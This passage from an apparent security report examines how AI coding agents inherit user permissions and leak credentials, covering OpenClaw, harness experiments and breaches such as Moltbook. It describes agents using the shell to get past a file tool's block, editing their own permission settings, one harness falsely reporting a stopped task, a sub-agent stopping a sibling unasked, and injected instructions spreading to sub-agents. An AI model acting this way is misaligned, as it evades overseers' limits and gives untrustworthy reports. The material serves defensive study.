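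Makers of message brokers most directly advertise that users no longer have to copy text between agents. This benefit is plausible, because carrying a code review from one terminal window to another is tedious. Askayo describes a shift from copying and pasting towards agents, but that concerns a person moving text in and out of a chatbot. The evidence about copying between agents still comes largely from the advertising.

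Usage data show that many users take advantage of the choice among rival models, which suggests that the choice appeals to them. *OpenClaw*, a page of figures from the model marketplace OpenRouter, lists 500 models that people have used with the assistant. The ten most used in the month it covers come from five companies: StepFun, MiniMax, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Nvidia. The figures exclude users who connect directly to Anthropic or OpenAI, so they don't show which models are most popular overall.

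OpenClaw's free MIT licence mattered mainly because it let other companies build on the software. Anyone can modify and sell it, and Tencent and Z.ai both announced services based on it. Panto reports that Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu offered one-click deployment, and *ASTELD* links the growth in March to Chinese adoption. Smaller firms joined in too. *ASTELD* counts more than 180 start-ups with combined revenue of about $320,000 a month, an average of less than $2,000 each.

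Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that ran mostly on OpenClaw, brought OpenClaw enormous publicity after opening on 28 January. If the dates in BestHub are right, OpenClaw had its record day two days earlier, so Moltbook amplified a surge that had already begun. Krebs on Security reports that Moltbook had more than 1.5 million registered agents in under a week. Researchers who found the site's database exposed discovered that only about 17,000 people owned those agents. In February Willison noted that a Super Bowl advertisement for AI.com had vaguely featured OpenClaw.

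Developers might also have installed OpenClaw because so many others had starred it. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* tested the general idea by changing the number of stars on GitHub projects and found no real effect on downloads. But it added only a few stars to little-known projects, while OpenClaw had 200,000 stars and a front-page story, so press coverage could still have had a large effect.

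### Bans, and companies that changed their minds

Security worries led to restrictions within weeks of the surge. In February 2026, Meta and other AI companies limited their employees' use of OpenClaw, according to a headline linked from Slashdot's *OpenClaw 2.0 Is Here, Ushering In the Era of 'Multiplayer' AI Coding* (2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus that month. By May, Microsoft was testing ClawPilot, its own desktop software based on OpenClaw.

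China's response was also split. In March the government restricted OpenClaw in state agencies, state-owned enterprises and banks, citing leaks, unauthorised deletion of data and excessive energy use. Meanwhile, local governments in several technology and manufacturing centres announced measures to build an industry around it. The two policies are compatible, since a city can subsidise start-ups while the state keeps the same software off its own office computers. The restrictions are therefore poor evidence that China is retreating from the software in general.

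Companies that wanted to adopt OpenClaw faced a different difficulty because volunteers still managed the project, which had to choose between remaining an experiment and becoming something businesses could rely on (Osawa and Drew, *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success*). Version 2.0 leans towards businesses. Its additions include shared cloud sessions, role-based permissions, approval controls and auditing (Franzen).

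### The price of an easy first run

Many of the features that helped these tools spread also give users more to protect. An assistant that can use existing logins, files and chat accounts is useful within minutes, and every restriction makes it a little less useful. Steinberger called limiting which files OpenClaw could reach "a hard game to find the right balance". The project's maintainers told GitHub that users complained when the limits were tightened, while looser limits risked security incidents.

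So far the balance between convenience and security has mostly favoured convenience. Rudolph explains that in version 2.0 the developers simplified much of the configuration and moved the rest out of the initial setup. Users reach a first conversation sooner, but those who are satisfied then may never look at the remaining settings or turn on protections that are off by default, such as the sandbox.

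Experienced users do extra work to secure these agents. The O'Reilly article describes spending a long time limiting network access, checking every skill and restricting file permissions, then moving the assistant off a home computer altogether. James Wilson, a technology editor who spoke to Krebs on Security, runs such agents only in isolation and behind strict firewall rules, but thinks many people are "just spinning this up on their laptop". In January, an OpenClaw maintainer warned that anyone who couldn't use a command line should not use it. Since August, newcomers have been able to do much of the setup by talking to the assistant in a browser.

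## How every agent comes to hold the user's permissions

A new agent starts with the permissions of the person who ran it, without the developer choosing this. Operating systems have started programs this way for decades, and it worked well enough while programs did roughly what their users expected.

### From the login to the last sub-agent

When the developer signs in to the laptop, the operating system attaches the developer's user ID to the session. Any program that starts in the session gets the same ID and passes it on to the programs it starts. For the testing agent, the chain looks like this:

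1. The developer opens a terminal, whose shell runs under the developer's ID.
2. The developer starts the harness from that shell, so the harness has the same ID.
3. The harness starts its local MCP servers, which also get the ID, even if a stranger wrote them.
4. The model asks to run the tests. The harness starts another shell for the command, and the ID passes to that shell and to every script in the test suite.
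5. The agent starts a sub-agent. This may be just another conversation inside the same harness process, in which case the operating system has nothing new to record.

When one of these programs tries to open a file, the operating system checks whether the developer's user ID has permission. If the file holds the token for publishing releases, the system can't distinguish the testing agent's request from the publishing agent's or the developer's own, because names such as "tester" and "publisher" exist only in the connecting tool and the prompts.

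A remote MCP server is an exception, because it runs under somebody else's account. But it often acts on an account the developer has signed in to, such as one on a code-hosting service, and the service can't identify which agent a request came from either.

In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how permissions pass from parent agents to sub-agents in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. They ran each tool five times in each of three permission modes, from its normal settings to a "bypass" mode. In all 45 runs, a sub-agent could write outside the project folder if and only if its parent could.

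They also confirmed that a process can read the environment variables of another process under the same user, including any API keys. When they asked a model to read such a key, it printed the key in all five runs with Codex CLI and in four of five with Claude Code. With Gemini CLI, the model masked the key every time, but the harness did not force it to.

### Why a role in a prompt is not an access limit

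Many developers give their agents different roles, with instructions such as "You are the tester. Never publish a release." These instructions make the model less likely to propose publishing. If it proposes publishing anyway and the harness runs the command, the operating system will allow it.

Li and colleagues judge such rules by three criteria from James Anderson's 1972 report for the US Air Force. An access control mechanism should check every access, the program it controls should be unable to alter it, and it should be simple enough to verify. A role in a prompt fails all three because the model may ignore it, hostile text from a file or web page enters the same input and can contradict it, and nobody can establish in advance what a neural network will do with a given sentence. A role can still help keep an agent on task if the agent has not been compromised.

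Checks in the harness's own code are stronger, but each covers only some of the ways to reach a file. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the project folder, even in bypass mode, but its shell tool had no such check. In five runs with a real model and no attack, the model used the shell to write a file outside the folder every time, four times after the file tool had blocked the attempt.

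Network access followed the same pattern. The web-fetching tools in Claude Code and Gemini CLI check which host they are contacting, but a shell command could reach an internal host under all three harnesses. The model used the shell this way in five of five runs with Codex CLI, one of five with Gemini CLI and none with Claude Code. All three harnesses ran the same model, so the difference probably comes from their prompts and the tools they offer. Codex CLI has no web-fetching tool, which leaves the shell as the obvious choice.

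Agents could also edit their own harness's settings file in bypass mode under all three harnesses, and in Gemini CLI's mode for approving edits. The researchers did not test whether the harness would adopt the changes, but a permission rule is much less reassuring if the agent can edit the file containing it.

### The protections that agents lack

These experiments were part of a broader comparison of agents and operating systems. The paper's title refers to ring 0, the processor's most privileged level, which operating systems reserve for their own core. Agents now do much of an operating system's work, such as managing files, starting processes and loading extensions. Li and colleagues asked whether agents also have an operating system's protections.

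They took 116 mechanisms from standard textbooks and looked for a counterpart to each in agents' documentation, source code and the research literature.

| Verdict | Mechanisms | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | 11 | Works much as it does in an operating system | Reading files |
| Degraded | 26 | Exists, but depends on the model's cooperation or on a check that another route avoids | A folder limit that the shell ignores |
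| Missing | 65 | The researchers found no counterpart | A memory limit for each task |
| Mutated | 14 | Exists, but behaves differently | An activity log that the agent can rewrite |

The paper also labels nine mechanisms as novel, meaning that operating systems have nothing comparable. For example, an agent that uses too much of its model's capacity also runs up a bill.

Only four of the 11 intact mechanisms are protections, and all four operate at the boundary between the agent and the computer. They can keep a harness and its sub-agents away from the rest of the machine, but they don't separate the agents inside that boundary. A sandbox around all three agents on the laptop would still let the testing agent read the publishing agent's token.

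The count of 65 is a careful judgement rather than a measurement. The researchers based 84 of the verdicts on documentation and design, without an experiment or a published result on the mechanism. They ran thirteen experiments covering 25 mechanisms. The results matched the earlier verdict for 16 mechanisms, made it more precise for seven, and changed it from missing to degraded for two. If the other verdicts changed at a similar rate, more than half of the mechanisms would still be missing. However, a missing mechanism is not always a security hole. The list includes a debugger, which matters far less than separate privileges.

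The experiments ran in containers without internet access, with one OpenAI model behind all three harnesses. In some runs, a script replaced the model to test whether the harness itself would block an action. In others, the model chose the actions, and the researchers repeated each of these runs five times. Even when all five gave the same result, the true rate could be as low as 57%, so the experiments are better evidence that something can happen than of how often it does.

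Several of the remaining results concern records that the agents rely on later:

- All three harnesses loaded a forged entry in a saved session as though the user had written it.
- A note that an agent saved to its memory file came back in the next session under all three. Deleting the file left a copy in the session's transcript.
- A false date in a file changed nothing in 30 runs, because the model checked the clock. The model accepted a false time from a tool in all 15 runs.
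- Claude Code reported that it had stopped a background task while the process kept running. Codex CLI stopped its task properly, and Gemini CLI had no tool for stopping one.

Some safeguards worked. None of the harnesses restored the earlier permission mode when resuming a session. Claude Code and Codex CLI can use a second model to review proposed actions. When the researchers made that model fail in five ways, both harnesses blocked the action every time. The researchers did not try to trick the reviewing model into approving something harmful.

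Li and colleagues reported the forged session entries and similar behaviour to the vendors, but judged that none of it was an exploit, because an attacker would first need write access to the user's files. That judgement is reasonable for a single agent, but when three agents run under one login on a laptop, each can already write to the others' saved sessions.

### What a parent agent passes to its children

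A sub-agent can inherit instructions and memories as well as permissions. In *When Child Inherits*, Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) assume that an attacker has already compromised one agent and ask how far the damage can spread through the agents it creates.

They model the agents as a tree, with a main agent at the root and exactly one parent for every other agent. Each agent has a role, such as retrieving documents, and each role has a list of permitted resources (tools, skills and outside services). An agent may also have capabilities such as starting child agents, stopping them or talking to the user. A parent can pass on all of its memory, a selected part or none, where memory includes both the conversation and saved notes. A child is either session-based, which means it keeps up a continuing conversation, or task-oriented, which means it does a job from a preset prompt and reports back.

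A secure system should follow three rules for a child *b* with parent *a*:

- **Memory.** The child's memory, m(*b*), contains nothing beyond what the parent chose to pass on. With full inheritance this means m(*b*) ⊆ m(*a*), and with no inheritance m(*b*) starts empty.
- **Resources.** The child can reach only what its role permits, or Access(*b*) ⊆ τ(ρ(*b*)), where ρ(*b*) is the child's role and τ gives the resources for that role.
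- **Termination.** An agent can stop another only if it has the capability to stop agents and is either the other's parent or the main agent.

The rules apply the principle of least privilege to a tree of agents. They don't directly cover three agents that a developer starts separately, because none has a parent, but they do apply to any sub-agents those three create.

Cai and colleagues found four ways real tools break these rules and demonstrated each on OpenClaw 3.13 in a container. They kept most of the default settings but switched on command-line access.

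Unrestricted memory inheritance can pass an agent's instructions on to the sub-agents it creates. The researchers told the main agent to read a certain file whenever a message contained the word "popcorn", then had it create a sub-agent to tell jokes about history. When they used the word with the sub-agent, it also read the file, though nobody had told it to. A hostile instruction given to the main agent could spread to every descendant in the same way if each agent copies its full memory to its sub-agents. Task-oriented sub-agents are safer because they receive the instruction only if it ends up in their starting prompt.

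The test doesn't show how the rule reached the sub-agent. According to the paper, OpenClaw lets the model decide whether to keep information in the chat or write it to a file, so the rule may have spread through a shared notes file instead of a copied conversation. The sub-agent followed the rule either way, but each route would need a different fix.

By default, OpenClaw gave sub-agents every tool except four for managing sessions, whatever their role. In the test, a sub-agent that the researchers had created for an unrelated purpose gave a disguised program permission to run, ran it and set it to start at login. OpenClaw didn't intervene at any step, and the program ran again after a restart. This required command-line access, which the researchers had switched on, but many people who use agents for programming will have done the same.

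Once a child agent is running, changes to its parent's memory don't reach it. A user could delete a hostile instruction from the parent and still have a child following it. The demonstration was narrower: the main agent read a shared file, found that it said "safe" and recorded it as verified, while a sub-agent changed the file to say "compromised". Any two programs that share a file without coordinating could have the same problem. The claim about deleted instructions therefore rests on convincing reasoning about OpenClaw's design, not on the demonstration.

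The researchers asked a sub-agent that reported the price of Bitcoin to stop a sibling that was tracking the price. It did so without asking their shared parent agent. The user would probably notice a missing price tracker, but an attacker could use the same method to stop an agent that checks the others' work.

All four weaknesses also appeared with five other models, from MiniMax, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI, so switching models is unlikely to help. The choice of tool made more difference. The paper compares OpenClaw's design with those of Hermes and Agent Zero, two other open-source agents that have only task-oriented sub-agents.

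| Weakness | OpenClaw | Hermes | Agent Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted memory inheritance | Yes | Limited to what the parent includes in the prompt | Limited to what the parent includes in the prompt |
| No resource limits by role | Yes | Yes, but harder to exploit; asks the user before some critical commands | Yes, but harder to exploit |
| Stale memory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stopping a sibling | Yes | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

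Hermes and Agent Zero do better mainly because they have fewer features. If their developers add session-based sub-agents, they could develop OpenClaw's other problems.

### The proposed capability registry

To fix the resource and termination problems, Cai and colleagues propose an Agent Capability Registry. When a parent starts a child, the registry records which tools the child's role requires. A separate enforcement program then checks every tool call against that record and refuses calls to any other tool. Nobody can change a record after the child starts, and an agent can stop only its own children. A parent also cannot grant anything it lacks, a restriction called attenuation that some access tokens also provide.

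The memory problems need two further mechanisms. The system would label each part of a parent's memory by sensitivity and pass on only the parts that suit the child's role. A shared log would record corrections and withdrawals, and each child would check it before acting on inherited memory. The paper leaves the accuracy of the labels to future work, which is a considerable gap because a hostile instruction may well arrive in text that looks routine.

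The paper proves that agents stay within their registered permissions and explains how each of the four attacks would fail, but it gives no measurements from a working version. The proof also covers only actions that pass through the enforcement program. A shell is a single tool that can do almost anything the user can. If the registry lets the testing agent run tests in an ordinary shell, the agent can still use that shell to read the publishing token or stop another agent's process. Gemini CLI's agent used a shell command to get past the file tool's refusal. The registry would suit agents that need only a few specific tools. Agents that write and test code usually need a shell, so they also need limits that the operating system enforces.

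### What separating access is worth

The earlier calculation for the registry token also applies to everything the agents can reach. If a developer runs five agents, each with an independent 2% chance of being hijacked over some period, the chance of at least one hijack is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If the agents share all their access, a single hijack exposes everything, so the expected fraction exposed is also about 9.6%.

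Now suppose the developer splits the access into five equal parts and gives each agent one part, with no way to reach the others. Each hijack exposes a fifth of the total, so the expected share exposed is 5 × 2% × 1/5 = 2%. The chance that at least one agent is hijacked is still 9.6%, but in nearly all of those cases only one is. The chance of losing all five parts is 0.02⁵, or about 1 in 310 million.

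One agent with all the access would also have an expected exposure of 2%, but a single compromise would expose everything. On these assumptions, five agents under a shared login have almost five times the expected exposure of one agent.

In practice, some parts are more valuable than others, so the expected loss is the sum of each agent's risk multiplied by the value of what it can reach. It therefore makes sense to give the most valuable access to the agent that reads the least outside text.

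### Agents that fail together

The weakest assumption is again that the agents' risks are independent, because the same hostile text may hijack every agent built on the same model. The agents may also share a harness, an add-on or a notes file, and they can pass the text to one another. The table compares independent risks with two alternatives. In the middle row, half of each agent's 2% risk comes from a common cause that hijacks all five agents at once.

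| How the agents fail | Chance of at least one hijack | Expected share exposed, shared access | Expected share exposed, separate access | Chance of losing everything, separate access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 9.6% | 9.6% | 2% | About 1 in 310 million |
| Half the risk in common | 5.9% | 5.9% | 2% | About 1% |
| Always together | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

With separate access, the expected exposure is 2% whether the agents fail independently or together, because it depends only on each agent's own risk. But a modest common cause of failure makes total loss much more likely, and if the agents always fail together, separating their access has no benefit.

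Research on ordinary mistakes suggests that models tend to fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Models agreed substantially more often when they shared a developer or base architecture, and when they were more accurate.

Using different companies' models may help less than a developer would hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Removing questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data made little difference.

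Neither result concerns hijacking, and a model that gets a forecast wrong is not necessarily easier to trick. However, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a suitable measure, the probability that two models are both wrong given that at least one is. For two agents with independent 2% risks of hijacking, the equivalent figure would be about 1%. A much higher figure in tests with hostile text would mean that separate permissions protect less than the simple calculation suggests.

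### What national cyber agencies advise

The most detailed official advice on agents' permissions is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive material. By that standard, an agent that can publish software to the public on its own has too much authority.

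In one of ASD's examples, a purchasing agent has wide access to email, contracts and financial systems. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action. To prevent this, the agencies want each agent to have its own identity and keys, so that systems can grant, refuse and record its access separately. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges, and any permission that one agent delegates to another should have an expiry time and a recorded history.

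Britain's NCSC published interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models did things that nobody had authorised. Mascellino (2026) reports in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* that the agency recommends giving each agent a distinct identity and short-lived credentials that cover only the task. It tells organisations to include keys and signed-in sessions when estimating how much damage an agent could do, and not to rely only on safeguards built into a model or agent framework.

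Experts outside these agencies also see permissions as a priority. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gathered the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and specialists, who ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance among the field's needs. The paper discloses that one co-author runs a company that sells oversight tools for agents, but the ranking came from the participants.

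On a laptop, the simplest way to give agents separate identities is to create an operating-system account for each one. The operating system could then block the testing agent from opening the publishing agent's token. The developer would have to sign in to each harness separately and set up a shared project folder. The agents would also need another way to exchange messages, because AX works only within one account, as does Claude Code's own messaging on macOS and Linux.

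## Where credentials are kept and how they leak

The token for publishing releases may be the most dangerous credential on the three-agent laptop, but the laptop holds many others. Each harness has a login with its model provider, MCP servers hold keys for the services they connect to, and the browser is signed in to almost all of the developer's accounts. A connecting tool either finds these credentials where other programs stored them or asks the developer for its own copies.

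### Five places to find a credential

An environment variable is a named value that the operating system keeps for each running program. When a harness starts a shell, the shell normally gets a copy of the harness's variables and passes them to every command it runs. If the developer sets an API key in the terminal before starting the testing agent, the key reaches the test suite and every package the tests load, unless the harness removes it first. Li and colleagues confirmed that unrelated programs running under the same login can read the key too.

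Keys for MCP servers are usually kept in configuration files. Winterford, Vakil and colleagues (2025), in *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind*, a report from the identity company Okta, explain that the harness reads a key from its configuration file, starts the local MCP server and passes it the key. They found that the default configuration files of Claude Desktop, Cursor and VS Code were world-readable, meaning that the files' own permissions let any user of the computer open them. Another user would still need permission to enter the folders above the file, so the risk varies between machines. The three agents can read the files either way. Running the MCP server in a container doesn't hide the key either, because Docker's `inspect` command displays the container's environment variables.

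A harness that signs in through a browser typically stores the resulting credentials in a login file in the home folder or in the operating system's keychain. With OAuth, these are often an access token, which expires after minutes or hours, and a refresh token, which is used to get new access tokens. A thief who copies only the access token loses access when it expires, but one who also copies the refresh token may keep access until the developer or the provider revokes that token.

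A browser session works in a similar way. After the developer signs in to a website, the browser stores a cookie that proves it, and anyone who copies a working cookie can usually skip both the password and the second factor. An agent that controls the developer's browser can use the session without copying the cookie, because the browser is already signed in.

Some connecting tools have their own secret store. Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* describes an early one, in which OpenClaw kept every API key in a single plaintext file that every skill could read.

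| Place | Who can read it | How long a stolen value works |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variable | The program, the programs it starts, and often others under the same login | For an API key, usually until someone revokes it |
| Configuration file | Any program under the same login, and sometimes other users | For an API key, usually until someone revokes it |
| Harness login file | Any program under the same login | Minutes or hours for an access token, much longer for a refresh token |
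| Browser session | The browser, and programs that can control it or copy and decrypt its data | Until it expires or the developer signs out |
| The tool's secret store | The tool, and any program that can open or unlock the store | As long as the credential inside it |

The type of credential often matters more than where it is kept. Winterford and colleagues reviewed plugins that connect security products to Microsoft's Security Copilot and found that 75% supported static API keys, 20% supported a username and password, and only 5% supported OAuth. The review dates from mid-2025, and OAuth support may have grown since then, because MCP's rules for remote servers have called for it since March of that year. Static keys can keep working for years. In *AI Agents Don't Understand Secrets. That's Your Problem*, Gus says that 70% of leaked secrets still work two years later, but the source is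 a developer's blog post, so the figure is only a rough guide.

### An agent reads a key, or runs code that does

Many projects keep their keys in a text file called `.env`, which programs load when they start. According to eve.gd's *Claude Code can consume transmit and compromise your env files* (2026), Claude Code can read this file and send its contents to the model provider even after the user has told it not to. This can happen without an attacker, because an agent fixing a program may open `.env` to check the program's settings, and the only safeguard is an instruction in the prompt.

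A hijacked agent can do the same on purpose. Even a model that resists hostile instructions may still run hostile code, which then reads the keys. The best measurements come from ARTEX, an AI tool for breaking into computer systems. Its agents share a container with their operator's passwords and keys, much as the three agents share a home folder, although a developer wouldn't install ARTEX to connect coding agents.

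The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026) reports on tests by the security company NebuSec, which set up decoy systems for ARTEX to attack. The decoys hid code in ordinary steps such as copying a repository or installing a helper package. ARTEX ran the code in 33 of 36 attempts across six decoys, and in all eight attempts on a seventh. NebuSec also planted eight direct prompt injections, and ARTEX followed none of them. NebuSec chose the scenarios, so 33 in 36 is not a success rate to expect elsewhere. The contrast with the prompt injections is more informative, because an agent that tests software has to run other people's code, and ignoring injected instructions does not protect a key that the code can read.

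### A password becomes a permission rule

A convenience feature in Claude Code has leaked passwords and keys from many projects. Suppose the testing agent needs to look something up in a test database:

1. The agent proposes a shell command that contains the database password.
2. Claude Code asks the developer for permission, and the developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again".
3. Claude Code saves the whole command, password included, as a rule in `.claude/settings.local.json` inside the project folder.
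4. The developer or the coding agent uploads the project to a public repository, and the settings file goes with it.

The security company Apiiro searched public GitHub repositories for this file in the first three days of November. Reed (2026), in *SecBlog Weekly 011*, reports that Apiiro found 104,185 copies and that 1,122 of them, or 1.1%, contained at least one real secret. Those files held 1,379 distinct secrets. Older versions of files, shared settings files and saved agent transcripts brought the total to 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. (InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) gives 1,122 as the number of secrets, but its figure of 1,160 for the other locations adds up to 2,539 only if the settings files held 1,379.)

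More than a third of the secrets open a database directly. Apiiro counted a secret as real if it either had a known provider's format or was a password next to a public address, and an AI reviewer agreed. Apiiro didn't try any of them, so some of the 2,539 may be dead or fake, although one organisation confirmed that its key still worked. The count also leaves out private repositories, which Apiiro couldn't search but which can leak the same file to every colleague and contractor with access.

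The risk grows with use. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* that one in ten settings files over 8 KB held a real secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 files under 500 bytes. Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with recent models, so a better model does not fix it. It also compared 16 coding agents and found that only Claude Code saves the full command by default. The fault is therefore specific to Claude Code's harness, and Anthropic could correct it.

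The same file also ends up in published software, which matters for the laptop's publishing agent. The AI security company Lakera examined about 46,500 npm packages. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that 428 packages included the settings file and that 33 of those files, in 30 packages, contained live credentials. That is about 8% of the files, compared with 1.1% on GitHub, and the gap is too large to be chance in a sample of 428. People who publish packages may approve more commands that contain tokens, or the two companies may have counted secrets differently. TechTalks adds that ordinary secret scanners tend to miss these credentials because they are inside saved commands.

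The numbers for an individual developer can be worse than either average. *37 Credentials in a JSON File I Thought Was Just Config* (2026) describes how a developer tidying a Claude Code settings file found 37 credentials in plaintext among the approved commands.

MCP servers had a similar problem earlier. Winterford and colleagues cite research by GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked secrets, on repositories listed in an unofficial registry of MCP servers. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 202 of the repositories, or 5.2%.

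Claude Code also has a shared settings file that developers receive when they copy a project, and anyone who can change the project can change that file. Check Point Research's *RCE and API Token Exfiltration Through Claude Code Project Files* describes how an attacker could use such project files to steal a developer's API token.

A tool's own updates can also expose a key that a developer has kept out of the configuration file. A common precaution is to write only the name of an environment variable in the file. AgentLair (2026) cites a bug report in which a routine OpenClaw update looked up the variable and permanently wrote the actual key into the file.

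### Prompts, transcripts and logs make copies

Once an agent reads a password, the harness sends it to the model provider with the rest of the prompt and usually saves it in the session's transcript. If the agent includes the password in a message, it also ends up in the connecting tool's database and in the transcript of every agent that receives the message. hcom lets agents read each other's transcripts, so other agents can find the password without receiving the message. Some of these transcripts also reach public repositories, according to Apiiro's count.

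A key typed as part of a command also ends up in the shell's history and the computer's list of running processes. GonkaGate's *Security Notes*, the documentation for an installer that sets up Claude Code, says the installer refuses keys entered this way for that reason. The installer instead asks for the key through a hidden prompt, then writes it into a Claude Code settings file, where any agent running under the same login can find it.

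OpenClaw 2.0 moved the assistant's past conversations into a SQLite database, according to *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026). SQLite doesn't encrypt its files unless a developer adds that feature, so the move alone wouldn't hide a password in an old conversation. The new version also masks secret values so that they don't appear in the model's context or the conversation history, according to ClawBeat's machine-written summary, *OpenClaw 2.0 출시* (2026). Masking should help protect secrets OpenClaw knows about, but probably not a password that an agent finds in a project file, because nothing marks that text as a secret.

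### Malware copies the whole folder

Infostealers are malicious programs that search a computer for passwords, cookies and keys and send them to a criminal. Winterford and colleagues warned in June 2025 that common infostealers already searched the folders where AI applications keep their settings. In February 2026, Hudson Rock, a company that tracks such infections, reported that an infostealer had copied a victim's OpenClaw files.

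The malware had no special feature for OpenClaw. It collected certain file types and folder names, and `.openclaw` was among the folders it took. The stolen files included:

- `openclaw.json`, with the user's email address and the token for the Gateway, OpenClaw's control server;
- `device.json`, with the private key that the user's device signs with when it connects;
- `soul.md`, `MEMORY.md` and other notes, which hold the assistant's instructions and what it has saved about its user.

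The Gateway token would let an attacker connect to the victim's assistant from elsewhere, but only if the Gateway's port is open to outsiders, which it isn't by default. The private key might help the attacker pass as a device the victim had already approved, but this also requires a connection to the Gateway. The attacker can use the notes without any connection, and the victim can't revoke them.

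The infection Hudson Rock documented shows that ordinary malware takes these files without specifically looking for them. The company expects criminals to build dedicated tools for stealing them, which is reasonable because they did so for browsers. Its claim of a possible "total compromise" of the victim's digital identity, which came from its own AI system, goes further than the evidence. Hudson Rock documented only one infection, didn't report that the thief had used the files, and sells protection against this kind of theft.

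### A central service exposes everyone at once

A laptop infection affects one user, but a hosted service may hold credentials for thousands. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Three days later, the security company Wiz told Moltbook's maintainer that anyone on the internet could read and change the site's database.

Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that Moltbook's web pages contained a key to its hosted Supabase database. This is normal, because the key identifies the project and rules inside the database are supposed to limit which records each visitor can see. Moltbook had no such rules, so anyone could use the key to access the whole database.

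Wiz found 1.5 million agent authentication tokens, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Each token gave full control of one agent's Moltbook account, but not of the computer the agent ran on. Relatively few people owned these agents, so there were far fewer victims than tokens.

Some of the private conversations contained OpenAI API keys in plaintext. 404 Media reported that Moltbook reset all of its own tokens, but only a key's owner or OpenAI could revoke an OpenAI key, and the owner might not have known that an agent had sent one. With the exposed write access, a stranger could also have put hostile instructions into posts that thousands of agents read.

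Moltbook closed the last exposed table just under three hours after Wiz reported the fault. Wiz describes no theft by anyone else, but another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the fault independently, so it was not hard to find.

In October 2026, attackers breached OpenCode Console, an online platform run by the maker of the open-source harness OpenCode, where some users store keys for model providers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenCode Breach Hits 1.4% of Console Users* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's reporting, says the attackers broke into an older system and affected 1.4% of Console's users. Developers then reported unauthorised charges on their AI accounts. The program that runs on developers' own computers was unaffected because, as co-founder Dax Raad put it, "those keys never come to us". OpenCode has not explained how it stored the keys or how the attackers got in.

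Storing keys locally would have protected users in this case, but in the Hudson Rock case the credentials were stolen from local storage. A credential stored both locally and remotely can be stolen from either place.

### Why encryption on disk does not stop an agent

OpenClaw 2.0 has a Secret Store for passwords and API keys. In its August 2026 review of the release, The Register criticised OpenClaw for not encrypting them on disk. Any program that can open the store's file can therefore read them, including malware and all three agents if they run under the same login. This is compatible with ClawBeat's account of masking, because a tool can keep a password out of the model's prompt and still leave it readable in a file.

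Encryption would stop some of the thefts described above. Hudson Rock reported an infostealer that copied files, and an encrypted file or backup is useless to a thief who doesn't also get the key. Auth0 argues that encryption is not the fix for OpenClaw's credentials. That is right about agents, but it understates how much encryption would help against simple file theft.

A credential is hard to protect from an agent that needs to use it. For the publishing agent to make a release while the developer is asleep, some program has to fetch the encrypted token, decrypt it without asking anyone, and pass the decrypted token to the publishing command. A hijacked agent can then request the token from the store as the harness does. It may also be able to read the token from the command's environment variables after the token has been decrypted. Or it can run the publishing command without obtaining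 the token, since the command uses the token on its behalf.

AgentLair makes the same point about the operating system's keychain, which protects a secret while it is stored but not while a program is using it. AgentLair has a commercial interest in this argument, but it holds for any store that unlocks automatically. A keychain that asked the developer before every use would protect the token better, but it would prevent releases overnight, when no one is there to approve them. The other option is a credential gateway, which keeps the token out of the agents' reach.

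### What is on the laptop

The inventory below assumes the developer has kept everything under one login and hasn't moved any credentials. "All three" means the three agents, plus any add-on, package or test code they run.

| Credential | Who needs it | Who can read it | How to revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry token | Publishing agent | All three | Delete it in the registry account, then check recent releases |
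| Code-hosting token or SSH key | Coding agent, to upload changes | All three | Remove it in the account's settings |
| Cloud key | None of the agents | All three | Disable it in the cloud account |
| Test database password | Testing agent | All three, and anyone who obtains a saved approval rule | Change it on the database server |
| Model-provider logins | Each harness, for its own provider | All three, unless a keychain restricts access by program | End all sessions in the provider's account, or delete the API key |
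| MCP servers' keys | The server that uses each key | All three, and possibly other users of the laptop | Revoke each key at the service it opens |
| Connecting tool's token and device key, if it has them | The tool and its control programs | All three | Generate a new token, remove the paired device and pair it again |
| Browser sessions | The developer | Any agent that can control the browser or copy and decrypt its data | Sign out of all devices at each service |

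The cloud key is the easiest to deal with because no agent needs it, so the developer can remove it from the laptop today. For most of the other credentials, one agent or program needs access, but everything else can read them too.

Deleting a leaked file does not revoke the credentials in it. Copies remain in Git history, transcripts and backups, and a stranger may already have downloaded the file. After a theft, the developer should first stop the agents and remove any malware, or the replacement credentials will be stolen too. It makes sense to revoke the registry token next, since a thief can use it to send hostile code to everyone who installs the software.

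## Credential gateways and tokens that narrow permission

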